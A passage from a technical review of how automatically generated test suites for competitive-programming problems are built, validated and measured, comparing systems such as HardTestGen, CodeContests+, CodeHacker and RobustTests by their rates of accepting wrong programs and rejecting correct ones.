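To measure test quality, He and colleagues took 1,253 problems, 653 from AtCoder and 600 from Codeforces, and had three models write ten programs for each. They also collected ten human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems. The labels came from official AtCoder tests and Codeforces verdicts. The table shows precision, averaged over four levels of difficulty. The last three columns add the kinds of input one at a time.

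| Programs written by | TACO | CodeContests | Direct inputs only | Plus range-based or stratified | Plus hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% | 51.6% | 42.4% | 64.7% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2% | 61.8% | 53.1% | 73.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 84.7% | 80.9% | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Humans | 81.5% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 79.1% |

Direct inputs alone do worse than both older datasets in every row. Generators account for most of the improvement, and hacking inputs add between 2 and 15 points. The hacking inputs make the suite stricter but lower the average TPR by less than one point.

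The differences are largest on hard problems. At difficulty 4 and above, the paper's hardest category, only 17.8% of the 7B model's programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, against 55.9% of those that passed the full HardTestGen suite. Even with the full suite, a model in training would get 44% of its rewards on these problems for wrong programs.

These last two figures are based on few programs, because the 7B model rarely solves a hard problem. Its AtCoder results at this level are consistent with counts as small as 13 correct programs among the 50 that TACO accepted and 14 among the 24 that HardTestGen accepted. With those counts, the 95% intervals would be about 16% to 40% for TACO and about 39% to 76% for HardTestGen. TACO is very probably the weaker suite here, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

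The benefit of hacking inputs also depends heavily on the platform. For the 7B model, these inputs raised average precision from 51.8% to 69.8% on Codeforces but only from 81.4% to 85.2% on AtCoder. Most of the Codeforces gain came from the second of the four difficulty levels, where precision rose from 40.7% to 93.3%.

The AtCoder figures are more reliable because He and colleagues could run every program on the official tests. On Codeforces they had to submit programs by hand, and they submitted 5% of the programs for problems on which the three datasets' suites agreed and 50% where the suites disagreed. They do not report whether they corrected the rates for this uneven sampling. Without a correction, the rates would overstate the differences between the suites, and with one, they would depend heavily on the few programs from the 5% sample. It seems safer to expect hacking inputs to add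 a few points than to expect fifteen.

On human submissions, TACO's average precision is 2.4 points higher than HardTestGen's, although HardTestGen is slightly ahead on the hardest problems (64.2% to 62.2%). He and colleagues say HardTestGen's advantage shrinks because slow programs, which large inputs are best at catching, make up a smaller share of human mistakes. But TACO's tests reject about 19% of correct human submissions, compared with 7% for HardTestGen's. For correct programs by GPT-4o, the figures are 25% and 4%. A faulty test that fails every program for a problem makes that problem useless for training, but it does not lower precision, because the suite then accepts no programs for that problem.

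Large tests can also reject correct programs. In a smaller comparison, He and colleagues ran tests from HardTestGen and SymPrompt on 163 programs written by GPT-4o. SymPrompt has a model write tests to cover as many paths through a program as possible. HardTestGen's tests caught all 36 slow programs and SymPrompt's caught none, so their precision was 95.8% and 62.3% respectively. But HardTestGen's tests accepted only 90.7% of the correct programs, while SymPrompt's accepted 94.7%. On one tree problem, HardTestGen's tests rejected three slow programs and also the only correct one, which ran just over the time limit. The researchers suggest using slightly smaller inputs or processors that match the judge's more closely.

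The pipeline also works with other models. On 500 AtCoder problems, precision at difficulty 4 was 84.2% with tests written by GPT-4o, 93.2% with Claude 4 Sonnet, 87.1% with Kimi K2 and 76.8% with Qwen3-Coder. All four test suites accepted at least 96% of the correct programs at that level. Precision presumably differs because stronger models write better hacks.

HardTestGen's test suites contain little redundancy. When He and colleagues removed a random 60% of the tests, precision fell by 5.9 points, compared with 0.6 points for the official AtCoder suites. A lab that runs only some of the tests to speed up training would therefore lose some precision.

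### One program with many settings

In CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues have a model read the statement, summarise the constraints, and list mistakes that contestants are likely to make and corner cases they may miss. The model then writes a single C++ generator with adjustable settings, and about 20 commands that run it with different values. For a problem about a garden divided into squares, with flowers on each square and a few squares reserved for buildings, the settings include the garden's size, the number of buildings, and the pattern, such as the same number of flowers everywhere, or buildings in the corners, in a line or in a block.

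Generating more tests this way takes almost no extra compute. Running each command once gives 25 tests per problem on average, and running it five times with different random seeds gives 98. The seed depends on the text of the command, so anyone who runs the same command gets the same test. A lab can use a small suite for training and a larger one for evaluation without calling the model again.

However, new seeds change the numbers in an input but not its pattern, which probably limits how much they can add. Wang and colleagues counted the problems whose test suite had both a TPR and a TNR of at least 90%, using up to 100 correct and 100 wrong human submissions for each of 10,166 problems. With 25 tests, CodeContests+ had over 80% more such problems than the original CodeContests, which has about four times as many tests. With 98 tests, it had almost twice as many as the original. The additional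 73 tests therefore increased the number of such problems by at most about a tenth.

A test suite can get better in this sense without getting harder. More than 4,000 problems in the original dataset had a TPR of 10% or less, which means their suites rejected at least 90% of correct programs along with the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues trace this to invalid inputs and to missing checkers for problems with several right answers. When they ran their validators on the mutated tests in CodeContests, only 67% of the inputs passed. Much of the increase in good problems must therefore come from repairing broken suites.

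Wang and colleagues report histograms and counts but no average TPR or TNR. *CodeContests-O* (2026), which presents a competing dataset, reports an average TNR of 81.5% for the original CodeContests and up to 89.4% for the larger versions of CodeContests+, so the new generators do catch more wrong programs on average. It also reports that the larger versions fail to keep a high TPR. This is plausible because each added test may be faulty, but it fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' finding that overall accuracy rose with the number of tests.

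### A checklist of extreme inputs

*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each. A model writes two input generators for each problem, one for 80 regular inputs and one for 20 corner cases. A model given a single prompt might write only typical inputs, so the separate quota guarantees some extreme ones.

The prompts start from an accepted solution instead of imagined mistakes. The model works out how fast the solution is and infers which slower algorithms the time limit should rule out. The prompt also lists structures to try for each type of problem. For trees, these include chains, stars (one centre joined to all other nodes), and binary trees in which a long chain replaces each node. For number problems, they include large primes, powers of two, and products of the smallest primes. For strings, the list suggests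 repeating the letter "a" throughout. The model therefore doesn't have to discover for itself that a chain defeats the naive tree program, but the list can't help with a mistake that is specific to one problem.

If a generator crashes, or its inputs make two accepted solutions disagree or exceed the limits, the model receives the error and revises its code, up to three times. About 80% of the problems had enough tests after two revisions, and the third added very few.

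Fu and colleagues report a TPR of 91.4% and a TNR of 87.8% for their new tests on programs by three DeepSeek models. The generated tests in CodeContests score 89.1% and 84.3%, and the public tests alone 71.9% and 47.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the labels come from the tests themselves rather than from a judge. A program counts as correct if it passes the public tests, the generated CodeContests tests and the new tests. A wrong program that passes all three suites is therefore labelled correct, which inflates the TNR. Each suite's TPR should also be exactly 100%, since every program labelled correct passes all three. The published values are lower, so either the labels or the rates must differ from the description. The gain of 3.5 points in TNR over CodeContests suggests an improvement, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison with judge verdicts.

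| | He and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes | Several Python functions, by kind of input | One C++ program and about 20 commands | Two Python programs |
| Source of hard cases | Flawed programs that the model describes first | Mistakes that contestants are likely to make | The accepted solution's speed and a checklist |
| Tests per problem | 39 on average | 25 to 98 on average | 86 on average |
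| Programs used to measure quality | Three models and humans | Humans | Three models |
| Source of labels | Official tests and judge verdicts | Labels collected with CodeContests | The test suites themselves |

The three systems' own figures are not comparable, because the programs and labels differ. TC-Bench, by Luo and colleagues, gives a better comparison because it ran five published methods on the same set of incorrect programs. The method of He and colleagues did best.

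All three systems depend on the model or the prompt writer thinking of the right kind of case. Zhou and colleagues add a step that avoids this. Besides large random inputs and inputs designed to break greedy algorithms and hash tables, their system generates every possible small input where the problem allows it. In the toy problem, there are 775 lists of two to four numbers between −2 and 2. Of these, 28 contain only negative numbers, so they would expose the program that starts both maxima at zero, even if nobody had thought of testing negative lists. Enumerating small inputs cannot catch slow programs, or errors such as integer overflow that appear only with large values. Catching these still requires a generator written to target them.

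## Writing tests against particular wrong programs

HardTestGen prompts a model to come up with flawed programs and write inputs to make them fail. Other systems give the model an existing incorrect program and prompt it for an input that makes that program fail.

People do this task by hand in the hacking phase of a Codeforces contest, when contestants read one another's programs and submit inputs that they expect to break them. Reading the program narrows the search. For example, a contestant who sees the line where a program for the toy problem starts both maxima at zero would know to try a list of negative numbers. A hack can still be hard to find, because the input has to obey the problem's constraints and also trigger the fault.

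### How well models break a given program

*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TestCase-Eval, a benchmark based on the hack. It contains 500 problems from Codeforces contests held in 2024 and 200 wrong human submissions for each, in C++, Python or Java. The researchers left out problems with several acceptable outputs and checked that ten accepted solutions to each remaining problem gave the same outputs.

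The benchmark has two tasks. In fault coverage, the model sees only the problem statement and writes N test inputs. If F(t) is the set of wrong programs that input t catches, and F the set of all wrong programs, the score is

Cov@N = |F(t₁) ∪ F(t₂) ∪ … ∪ F(t_N)| / |F|

which is the share of wrong programs that at least one of the inputs catches. In fault exposure, the model also sees one wrong program and has a single input with which to break it. The score is the share of programs broken.

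| | Coverage, 1 input | Coverage, 20 inputs | Exposure of a given program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.8% | 90.9% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% |

Qwen3-32B, an open model, scored highest of the 19 models on both tasks. With 20 inputs it nearly matched the humans, but when it had to break a given program it succeeded less than half as often as they did. The human scores are rough because they are averages for two experienced contestants on 20 problems, but the small sample can't explain a gap of 50 points.

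Seeing the program seems to have barely helped the models. Of the 19 models, 16 scored lower on exposure than on coverage with one input, where they saw no program. The exposure task uses a selected subset of the wrong programs, so this doesn't prove that the code confused the models. But human experts scored 37 points higher on exposure than on coverage with one input. Slow programs were especially difficult. Qwen3-32B broke 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21.2% of those that exceeded the time limit.

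These scores date from 2025, and later models do better at similar tasks.

### Returning the errors to the test writer

A hack needs only one wrong program, but datasets of contest problems often have hundreds per problem, and *CodeContests-O* uses them to revise a whole test suite. GPT-5 first reads the problem statement, lists constraints and likely pitfalls, and writes a test generator and a set of commands to run it, much as in CodeContests+. The system then runs the resulting tests on solutions already labeled correct or wrong, with an average of 309 correct and 594 wrong per problem.

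The model gets a report of the correct solutions that failed, the wrong solutions that passed, and any crashes. It works out the likely causes, edits the faulty parts of the generator, and replaces or adds commands. In the toy problem, the report might show that the program that starts both maxima at zero passed every test. The model could then add a setting for the range of values and a command that draws only negative numbers. The cycle runs at most three times and ends early once the test suite reaches a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 90%.

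| | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original CodeContests | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| First draft, before any feedback | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| After one round | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| After two rounds | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| After three rounds | 89.4% | 90.9% |

TNR rose from 81.5% to 90.9% overall, and 7.9 of those 9.4 points came from the first draft, before any feedback. The three rounds of feedback added the other 1.5 points by catching about one in seven of the wrong programs that the first draft had let through. TPR rose by 3.3 points, nearly all in the first round, so feedback did more to repair tests that rejected correct programs than to find missing tests. The averages probably understate what feedback does for a weak suite, because they include problems whose first draft met both targets and so received no feedback.

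### Attacking one submission at a time

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is closer to human hacking. Its system attacks individual submissions that pass the CodeContests+ tests but are labeled wrong in the dataset. There are about 6,000 such submissions.

After a calibration phase, in which the system checks its own validator and checker, a model acting as code analyst studies the submission. It can run the program on small inputs rather than guess what the code does. If it suspects that the program fails on disconnected graphs, for example, it tries a graph with two isolated nodes. It can also write Python scripts to count the operations in the worst case or to check whether an intermediate value exceeds the 64-bit limit.

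The system then has three ways to build the attack, including stress tests and targeted attacks. A stress test uses the largest allowed sizes and extreme structures, such as very lopsided trees. In a targeted attack, the model follows the analyst's plan and writes a C++ generator that turns the small probe into a full-sized input. The input counts as a hack if the validator accepts it, the standard solution handles it and the submission fails. Otherwise the model revises its attempt, up to five times.

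The third kind of attack applies to programs that use hashing. Such a program may compare long strings by converting each to a number below some fixed M and comparing the numbers. It will then wrongly treat two different strings as equal if they have the same number, which is called a collision. When M is small enough, the system generates random strings until it finds a collision, which takes roughly √M strings. For M around a billion, 37,000 strings give an even chance of one. For common hashes with fixed constants, the system can calculate a collision directly with lattice reduction, a method from number theory. The attack broke all of the submissions that were open to it, about 0.4% of the total.

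Success depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the submissions and GPT-5-Mini 51.4%. Qwen3-32B, the best model on TestCase-Eval, broke only 23.6% despite the extra tools and attempts, presumably because these submissions had already passed a fairly strong test suite. DeepSeek V3.2 fell to 23.8% with its reasoning mode switched off.

The individual parts of the system mattered less. GPT-5-Mini's success rate fell from 51.4% to 46.6% when it could not revise. Removing the code analyst lowered the rate by 1.5 points, and removing the stress test lowered it by 1.3.

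Shi and colleagues added the hacks to the CodeContests+ suites for 2,000 problems. On the 1,000 with a single correct output, TNR rose from 85.7% to 96.3% and TPR fell from 96.0% to 95.9%. On the other 1,000, which need a checker, TNR rose from 84.0% to 96.1% and TPR fell from 96.6% to 96.4%. About three quarters of the wrong programs that used to pass now fail. This is a larger share than any single model broke directly, probably because a hack written for one program often breaks others with the same mistake. Combining hacks from several models would also raise the share.

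This gain is much larger than the 1.5-point gain from feedback in *CodeContests-O*, but the two figures aren't comparable. The two papers report different results even for the same dataset, HardTests, which He and colleagues built with HardTestGen. *CodeContests-O* reports a TPR of 68.1% and a TNR of 89.2%, while Shi and colleagues report 98.3% and 79.3% on problems with a single correct output. Shi and colleagues used a different sample of problems, tested only C++ programs, and removed invalid inputs first. An invalid input can make both correct and wrong programs fail, so removing it tends to raise TPR and lower TNR. A high TNR with a low TPR may therefore come partly from invalid inputs.

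### Choosing tests that catch different faults

Both systems need submissions with known verdicts, which many problems lack. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) have a model write the wrong programs as well. Their pipeline, RobustTests, uses three prompts to get subtly faulty programs from the model Kimi K2, and runs each prompt three times. One prompt is for programs that fail on edge cases, another is for programs with faults on rarely used code paths, and the third is for programs that fail on special inputs.

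The pipeline runs every program on the problem's existing tests, the base suite, and keeps only the programs that pass some tests and fail others. A program that fails every test is too easy to catch. If several programs fail exactly the same tests, the pipeline keeps only one.

The pipeline then gives the model the problem, a correct solution and a batch of the faulty programs, and the model writes tests that the correct solution should pass and the faulty ones should fail. The pipeline adds these tests to the base suite, removes inputs that a validator rejects, and recomputes the expected outputs with the reference solution. It also drops any test that all the faulty programs pass.

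This can leave hundreds of tests, many of which catch the same faults. To choose among them, RobustTests records which programs fail each test. Here is an invented example for the toy problem, with six tests and four faulty programs. A 1 means the program fails the test.

| Test | Starts both maxima at zero | Compares every pair | Skips the last element | Prints one position twice if the two largest are equal |
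|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: −5, −2, −9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: −7, −3, −8, −20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: 200,000 random numbers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: 2, 4, 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5: 7, 7, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6: −9, −4, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose tests 1, 3, 4 and 5 form the base suite and the model wrote tests 2 and 6. Each program fails exactly one base test, so all four programs stay in the pool. Test 2 is redundant because its row is the same as test 1's. Test 6 rejects two programs, so tests 3, 5 and 6 together reject all four, which makes tests 1 and 4 unnecessary too. But if the suite keeps all its base tests, test 6 is redundant instead.

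RobustTests selects tests using k-means clustering rather than searching for the smallest set that rejects every program. The clustering sorts the rows into a chosen number of groups so that rows in a group are as similar as possible. RobustTests then goes round the groups, taking the test nearest the centre of each, until it has enough. With five groups, tests 1 and 2 fall in the same group, so a budget of five tests includes only one of them.

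With four groups, the best grouping also puts tests 4 and 6 together, and picking any one test from each group still rejects all four programs. With three groups, tests 1, 2, 4 and 6 end up together, and tests 1, 2 and 6 are equally close to the group's centre. The suite rejects all four programs if the algorithm picks test 6, but if it picks test 1 or 2, the program that skips the last element passes. A suite chosen under a tight budget can therefore miss a fault even when the available tests could catch every fault.

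Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AtCoder problem about restoring the edge lengths of a tree. The base suite had 177 tests. The filter left 12 faulty programs, and the model wrote 75 more tests to catch them. Of the 252 tests, the validator rejected two, and another two caught none of the faulty programs. Clustering reduced the remaining 248 to 40.

The rule for selecting faulty programs excludes those that pass the base tests, which are the ones that earn undeserved rewards. Suppose a fifth program for the toy problem starts both maxima at −1,000,000 instead of zero. It passes all four base tests, so the pipeline discards it. The pipeline can't distinguish it from a program that the model meant to break but that is correct. The base suite already rejects every faulty program in the pool, so the new tests help only if they also catch faulty programs outside the pool.

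*Combinatorial Synthesis* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a method for creating new coding tasks, has a model write solutions that are nearly right. It then shows the model which of them passed the tests, so that the model can improve the test generator. This targets real gaps in the tests, but if a supposedly flawed solution is actually correct, the model may look for a bug that isn't there. On 5,000 tasks, the step raised the average number of tests from 14.75 to 34.78. Test quality, as scored by a language model, rose from 72.9 to 81.4 out of 100, but this is weaker evidence than a count of wrong programs caught.

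### Searching for inputs on which programs disagree

All these methods need a correct solution to supply expected outputs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, train a model to find useful inputs without one. The model receives a problem and two candidate programs, runs them in a sandbox over several turns, and writes a generator for an input on which their outputs differ. If the input is valid and the problem has only one acceptable output for each input, at least one of the programs is wrong.

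The researchers first trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 60,000 successful attempts by a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the input is valid and the two outputs differ, 0 if the outputs are the same, and −1 if the input is invalid or the generator is empty. Without the penalty, the model could learn to tell programs apart using invalid inputs, on which even two correct programs may behave differently.

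The inputs serve mainly to choose one program out of many. All the candidates run on every input, and for each input, the programs that give the most common output get one vote each. If five of eight programs print 12 and three print 9, each of the five gets a vote. The program with the most votes across all the inputs is chosen.

With 64 candidate programs from a Qwen3 model and 512 inputs per problem, this raised accuracy on USA Computing Olympiad problems from 62.8%, the accuracy of a randomly chosen candidate, to 74.5%. Using inputs from ordinary random generators instead gave 70.2%. On 64 recent Codeforces problems, accuracy was 33.2% for a randomly chosen candidate, 40.1% with random generators and 46.4% with this method. The advantage over random generators was smaller elsewhere, and on OJBench, a harder benchmark, it was less than one point (34.9% against 34.1%).

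The trained 30-billion-parameter model did better than a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, used in the same way but without the special training, on both benchmarks where the researchers compared them.

The search can also reveal gaps in an existing suite. In one problem, the player repeatedly removes two adjacent numbers from a list and scores the difference between them, and the program must print the highest possible total. Two programs had passed all the benchmark's tests. The trained model then proposed the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, for which one program printed 159 and the other 167. The correct answer is 159. Removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79 gives 21 + 61 + 77 = 159, and no legal sequence gives more. The program that printed 167 had tracked incorrectly which numbers were adjacent.

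When two programs disagree on an input, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. A vote can pick the wrong program if most candidates share a mistake, and if both programs in a pair have the same bug, there may be no input that separates them. Before an input that does separate them can be added to a reward suite, someone still has to find its correct output, usually with a reference solution. Ma and colleagues suggest using these inputs in reward suites but tested them mainly for choosing between programs.

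### What extra rounds add to a first suite

Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, measured the value of showing a model what its first suite missed, which none of the earlier comparisons isolates. The experiment was preregistered, with its design and planned analysis made public before it began. It used four Python modules instead of contest problems, and the wrong programs were mutants generated by the tool mutmut.

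For each module, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote five separate test suites. Otterson froze each suite and recorded which mutants survived it. The same model, prompted differently to act as a critic, then saw the surviving mutants and wrote tests to kill them, for up to four rounds. New tests counted only if they passed twice on the original module. Freezing the suites matters because their quality varies by chance. On one module, the five initial suites killed between 29 and 45 of the same 69 mutants, so a difference between two fresh runs could be due to chance alone.

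On average, the critic killed 78.3% of the mutants that the first suite had missed, with a 95% interval of 59.2% to 93.5%. The rate varied from 50% on one module to 99% on another. Some of the remaining mutants may be equivalent to the original program.

The critic only added tests, so its contribution could not have been negative. The experiment compared it with stopping after the first suite, and had no baseline that asked for the same number of additional tests without showing the surviving mutants. Some of the 78% might therefore have come from more tests of any kind. The critic could also see the mutants it was scored on, so the figure estimates how well a model can fill known gaps.

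With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as the critic, the tests killed 17.8 percentage points more of the survivors than Claude's did (interval 3.9 to 34.7), and the total cost was $2.01 rather than $11.14. But 39 of the 66 additional kills came from a single run in which one of Claude's replies broke the format rules and the next hit the output length limit, so both scored zero. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Terra writes better tests than Claude.

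### Programs that the tests were not written against

The main objection to this work is that a test suite tuned to known wrong programs may miss new ones that a model writes during training. The more specific the tests are, the more serious this problem is. To catch the program that starts its maxima at −1,000,000, a model might write a list of numbers around −2,000,000. That list would miss a program that starts at −10,000,000, while a list in which every number is −1,000,000,000 would catch both. Tests that rely on hash collisions are extremely specific, because two strings that collide under one program's constants will usually not collide under another's. By contrast, tests that use the most extreme allowed value, or a chain instead of a random tree, tend to catch many related mistakes.

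The published TNR gains are weak evidence of how well the tests catch new wrong programs, because *CodeContests-O* and Shi and colleagues both measured them on pools that include the programs their systems had worked against. The exception is the first draft of the tests in *CodeContests-O*, which GPT-5 wrote before seeing any results from the pool. That draft rejected 89.4% of the wrong programs.

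Better evidence comes from running the tests on programs that weren't used to write or choose them. In a HumanEval experiment by Liu and colleagues, tests chosen to reject other models' wrong programs also caught most of GPT-4's wrong programs, although the experiment only selected among existing tests.

Shi and colleagues also ran new programs written by several models on test suites that included their hacks, which target human submissions. The share of programs that passed fell in every case.

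| Model | Passed original tests | Passed with hacks added | Share of passing programs newly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 81.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 78.4% | 76.7% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 78.6% | 76.5% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 61.9% | 59.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 51.0% | 47.5% | 6.9% |

Nobody labelled these programs independently, so some of the newly rejected ones may be correct. Probably few are, because the same kind of tests lowered TPR by only about 0.2 points on human submissions. The hacks seem to catch additional wrong programs, and they catch more from weaker models, which write more wrong programs. The table can't show how many wrong programs still pass.

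Zhang and colleagues report a similar but weaker result. They had Qwen3-32B write ten programs for each of about 3,300 problems. Fewer of these programs passed the full RobustTests suites than passed suites built without the new tests or without the clustering step. But about 10% of the tests that their validator accepted were still invalid, so an unknown share of the drop comes from rejecting correct programs.

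A stricter trial would divide the wrong programs into two groups, show only one group to the test writer and measure the TNR on the other. The programs could be divided by the failure patterns that Luo and colleagues used to build TC-Bench, with each pattern assigned entirely to one group. A random division would make the trial too easy, because both groups would contain the same common mistakes.

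Ma and colleagues' method partly avoids the problem because it searches for inputs after the new programs exist. On the olympiad problems, voting with its inputs selected correct programs more often than voting with the official test inputs. However, each input requires a separate search with several rounds of running code.

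## Checking that the generated tests are themselves correct

Language models make mistakes in the tests they write, and these mistakes mostly hurt correct programs. One faulty test is enough to deny the reward to every correct solution of a problem, so even a low error rate per test can affect many problems. If 1% of tests are faulty and the faults are randomly distributed, about a third of suites with 39 tests, the average for HardTestGen, have at least one faulty test.

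### Three ways a test can be wrong

A generated test can have an illegal input or a wrong expected output, or its checker can misjudge an answer. Here is how each fault might look in the toy problem, where a program prints the positions of the two elements with the largest sum.

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal input | The list 3,000,000,000, 2, 1, although no element may exceed 1,000,000,000 | In a correct program that stores elements in 32 bits, the first one wraps round to a negative number, and the program prints "2 3" instead of "1 2": false negative |
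| Wrong expected output | On −5, −2, −9, the reference picks the numbers furthest from zero and prints "1 3" instead of "1 2" | Correct programs fail, and a program with the same bug passes: both |
| Checker too strict | On 8, 5, 5, a text comparison rejects "1 3" because the reference printed "1 2" | False negative |
| Checker too lenient | On 8, 5, 5, the checker only confirms that the two positions differ, so it accepts "2 3" | False positive |

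Adding a test can only make a suite stricter, so an illegal input never lets a wrong program through directly. Wang and colleagues say that illegal inputs cause both kinds of error. Wrong programs probably get through because illegal inputs take the place of legal ones that would have caught a bug. A wrong expected output can do more harm. If the faulty reference in the second row computes every expected output, a program with the same bug passes the whole suite while correct programs fail, so training rewards the model for writing the bug.

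When a model writes both the input and the expected output, most of its errors are in the output. In *NEXUS*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write tests from the problem descriptions of seven benchmarks, then examined the faulty tests by hand. They report figures for six of the benchmarks, where 79.7% to 91.4% of the errors were in the expected output and the rest were in the input. These percentages are rough, because they could come from as few as 9 faulty tests on HumanEval and 69 on LiveCodeBench, but the pattern is the same on all six. This makes sense because a legal input only has to obey the stated limits, while writing the expected output requires the model to solve the problem and work through the solution without running code.

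### Checking the inputs

Most pipelines avoid this difficulty by running a trusted solution to get the expected output. But the validator that keeps out illegal inputs is usually a program that a model wrote, so it needs checking too. (Human problem setters slip as well. Wang and colleagues mention a faulty test in the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest.)

Wang and colleagues run each validator on the example inputs in the problem statement. The examples are legal, so a validator that rejects one must be wrong, and the model is then given the error and revises its code. But a validator that fails to check a constraint also accepts the examples, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find such omissions.

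One of their published validators seems to have a gap of this kind. The problem describes countries on a map as polygons, which may touch but not overlap. The validator reports an overlap if a corner of one country lies strictly inside another, or if two borders cross. Two countries with identical outlines meet neither condition, because their corners lie on each other's borders and their edges coincide. The validator would therefore accept a map on which two countries occupy the same territory.

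He et al. deliberately leave some gaps in their input validators. In their prompt, they ask the model to check everything the problem statement guarantees, unless a check would take too long or make the code too complex. In one of the prompt's examples, the input is a list derived from a hidden permutation. Each number in the list is the sum of the permutation elements that come before the element at that position and are smaller than it. Checking whether a suitable permutation exists would mean solving the problem, so the validator only checks the list's length. It would accept a list that begins with 3, although the first number must be 0 because nothing comes before it. They justify this gap in the prompt by explaining that a generator can easily start from a real permutation.

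Zhou and colleagues look for omissions directly. For each problem, a model writes 10 legal probe inputs and 30 that break a rule only slightly. In the toy problem, a list of 200,001 elements would be a good illegal probe. The model also writes three validators, and the system keeps the one that classifies the most probes correctly.

Shi and colleagues repair a single validator instead of choosing among several. Before their system attacks any submission, it tries to make the validator accept an illegal input and reject a legal one, such as the smallest allowed n. If either attempt works, the model rewrites the validator. Human experts step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems where the check needs a difficult algorithm. For example, the problem statement may guarantee that a graph has a route visiting every node exactly once, which the validator must then confirm.

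In both systems, a model decides which probes are legal. If it misreads a constraint, it may write a wrong probe and a wrong validator that agree with each other. Shi and colleagues therefore reviewed every validator and checker that their system had changed. They also had expert programmers inspect 600 of the resulting hacks, all of which were legal. This puts the share of illegal hacks below about 0.5% at 95% confidence.

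When applied to older datasets, their validators accept 71.4% of the inputs in CodeContests and 81.8% of those in TACO as legal, compared with 97.3% in HardTests and 99.7% in CodeContests+. HardTests and CodeContests+ were built with validators, and they have a much higher share of legal inputs even though the validators used to build them have gaps.

### Checking the checkers

About a quarter of contest problems accept more than one answer. One example in the prompts of He and colleagues gives a graph with some undirected edges and asks for a direction for each so that the graph has no cycles. The program prints "YES" and the directed edges, or "NO" if this is impossible. A checker that compares only the first word accepts any graph after "YES", while one that compares the full text rejects every valid graph except the reference's. A correct checker must confirm that the printed edges exist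 in the input and form no cycle.

When a problem has a single answer, Wang and colleagues have a model choose from ready-made checkers, such as one that allows small rounding errors in decimals. Otherwise the model writes its own. They test each checker on the sample in the problem statement, using the sample output both as the program's answer and as the reference. This catches a checker that rejects the sample answer, but a checker that only compares text always passes, because the two outputs are identical. They report that their checkers err more often by rejecting correct answers than by accepting wrong ones, so the test is weakest against the more common error.

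The two-sided attack by Shi and colleagues tries to make the checker accept a wrong answer that looks right, and to make it reject a valid answer that differs from the reference. If the model wrongly labels an answer as valid, it could loosen a good checker. To guard against this, the system uses only tiny inputs, requires the model to derive the answer step by step, and has a second model review the derivation.

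On the 1,000 problems in the sample that need a checker, repairing the validators raised TPR from 95.3% to 95.5% and lowered TNR from 82.2% to 82.1%. TNR fell because some wrong programs had failed only on illegal inputs. Repairing the checkers then raised both rates, TPR to 96.6% and TNR to 84.0%.

Zhou and colleagues choose the best of three checkers, again using 40 probes. They also handle interactive problems, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge. For these, the model creates faulty versions of the reference solution by making small changes, and the system picks the judging program that accepts the original and rejects the most faulty versions. To compare their test suites with older ones, they ran 26 human submissions, half of them correct, for each of 7,538 problems.

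| Tests | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% |

Every suite rejects a larger share of the correct programs than the share of wrong programs it accepts. The second column seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding that CodeContests+ rejects only about 4% of correct programs. Illegal inputs can't explain the difference, because Shi and colleagues' own validators accept nearly all CodeContests+ inputs. They tested only C++ programs and copied Codeforces' compiler setup, so slower languages and different machines may account for much of the difference.

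Picking the best of three validators and checkers probably contributes little to AutoCode's lead when the model is strong. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, with GPT-5 writing the tests, the full system rejected 1.2% of correct programs, compared with 1.3% or 1.4% without the selection steps. The difference is within the margin of error.

### Expected outputs from trusted solutions

The audit of AtCoder submissions by Xie and colleagues showed that even a solution accepted by a contest judge may be wrong. For this reason, He and colleagues run up to eight human solutions to each problem on all the inputs and look for two that agree on more than 90% of them. With 39 inputs, the two may disagree on at most three. The suite includes only the tests on which the pair agrees.

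Agreement also filters out some illegal inputs, since correct programs often behave differently on inputs that the problem rules out. On the list that starts with 3,000,000,000, a program that uses 64-bit numbers gives a different answer from one that uses 32-bit numbers. The filter can miss an illegal input if two 32-bit programs fail in the same way. The rule also requires only two matching solutions, so two with the same bug could satisfy it even if the other six disagreed with them.

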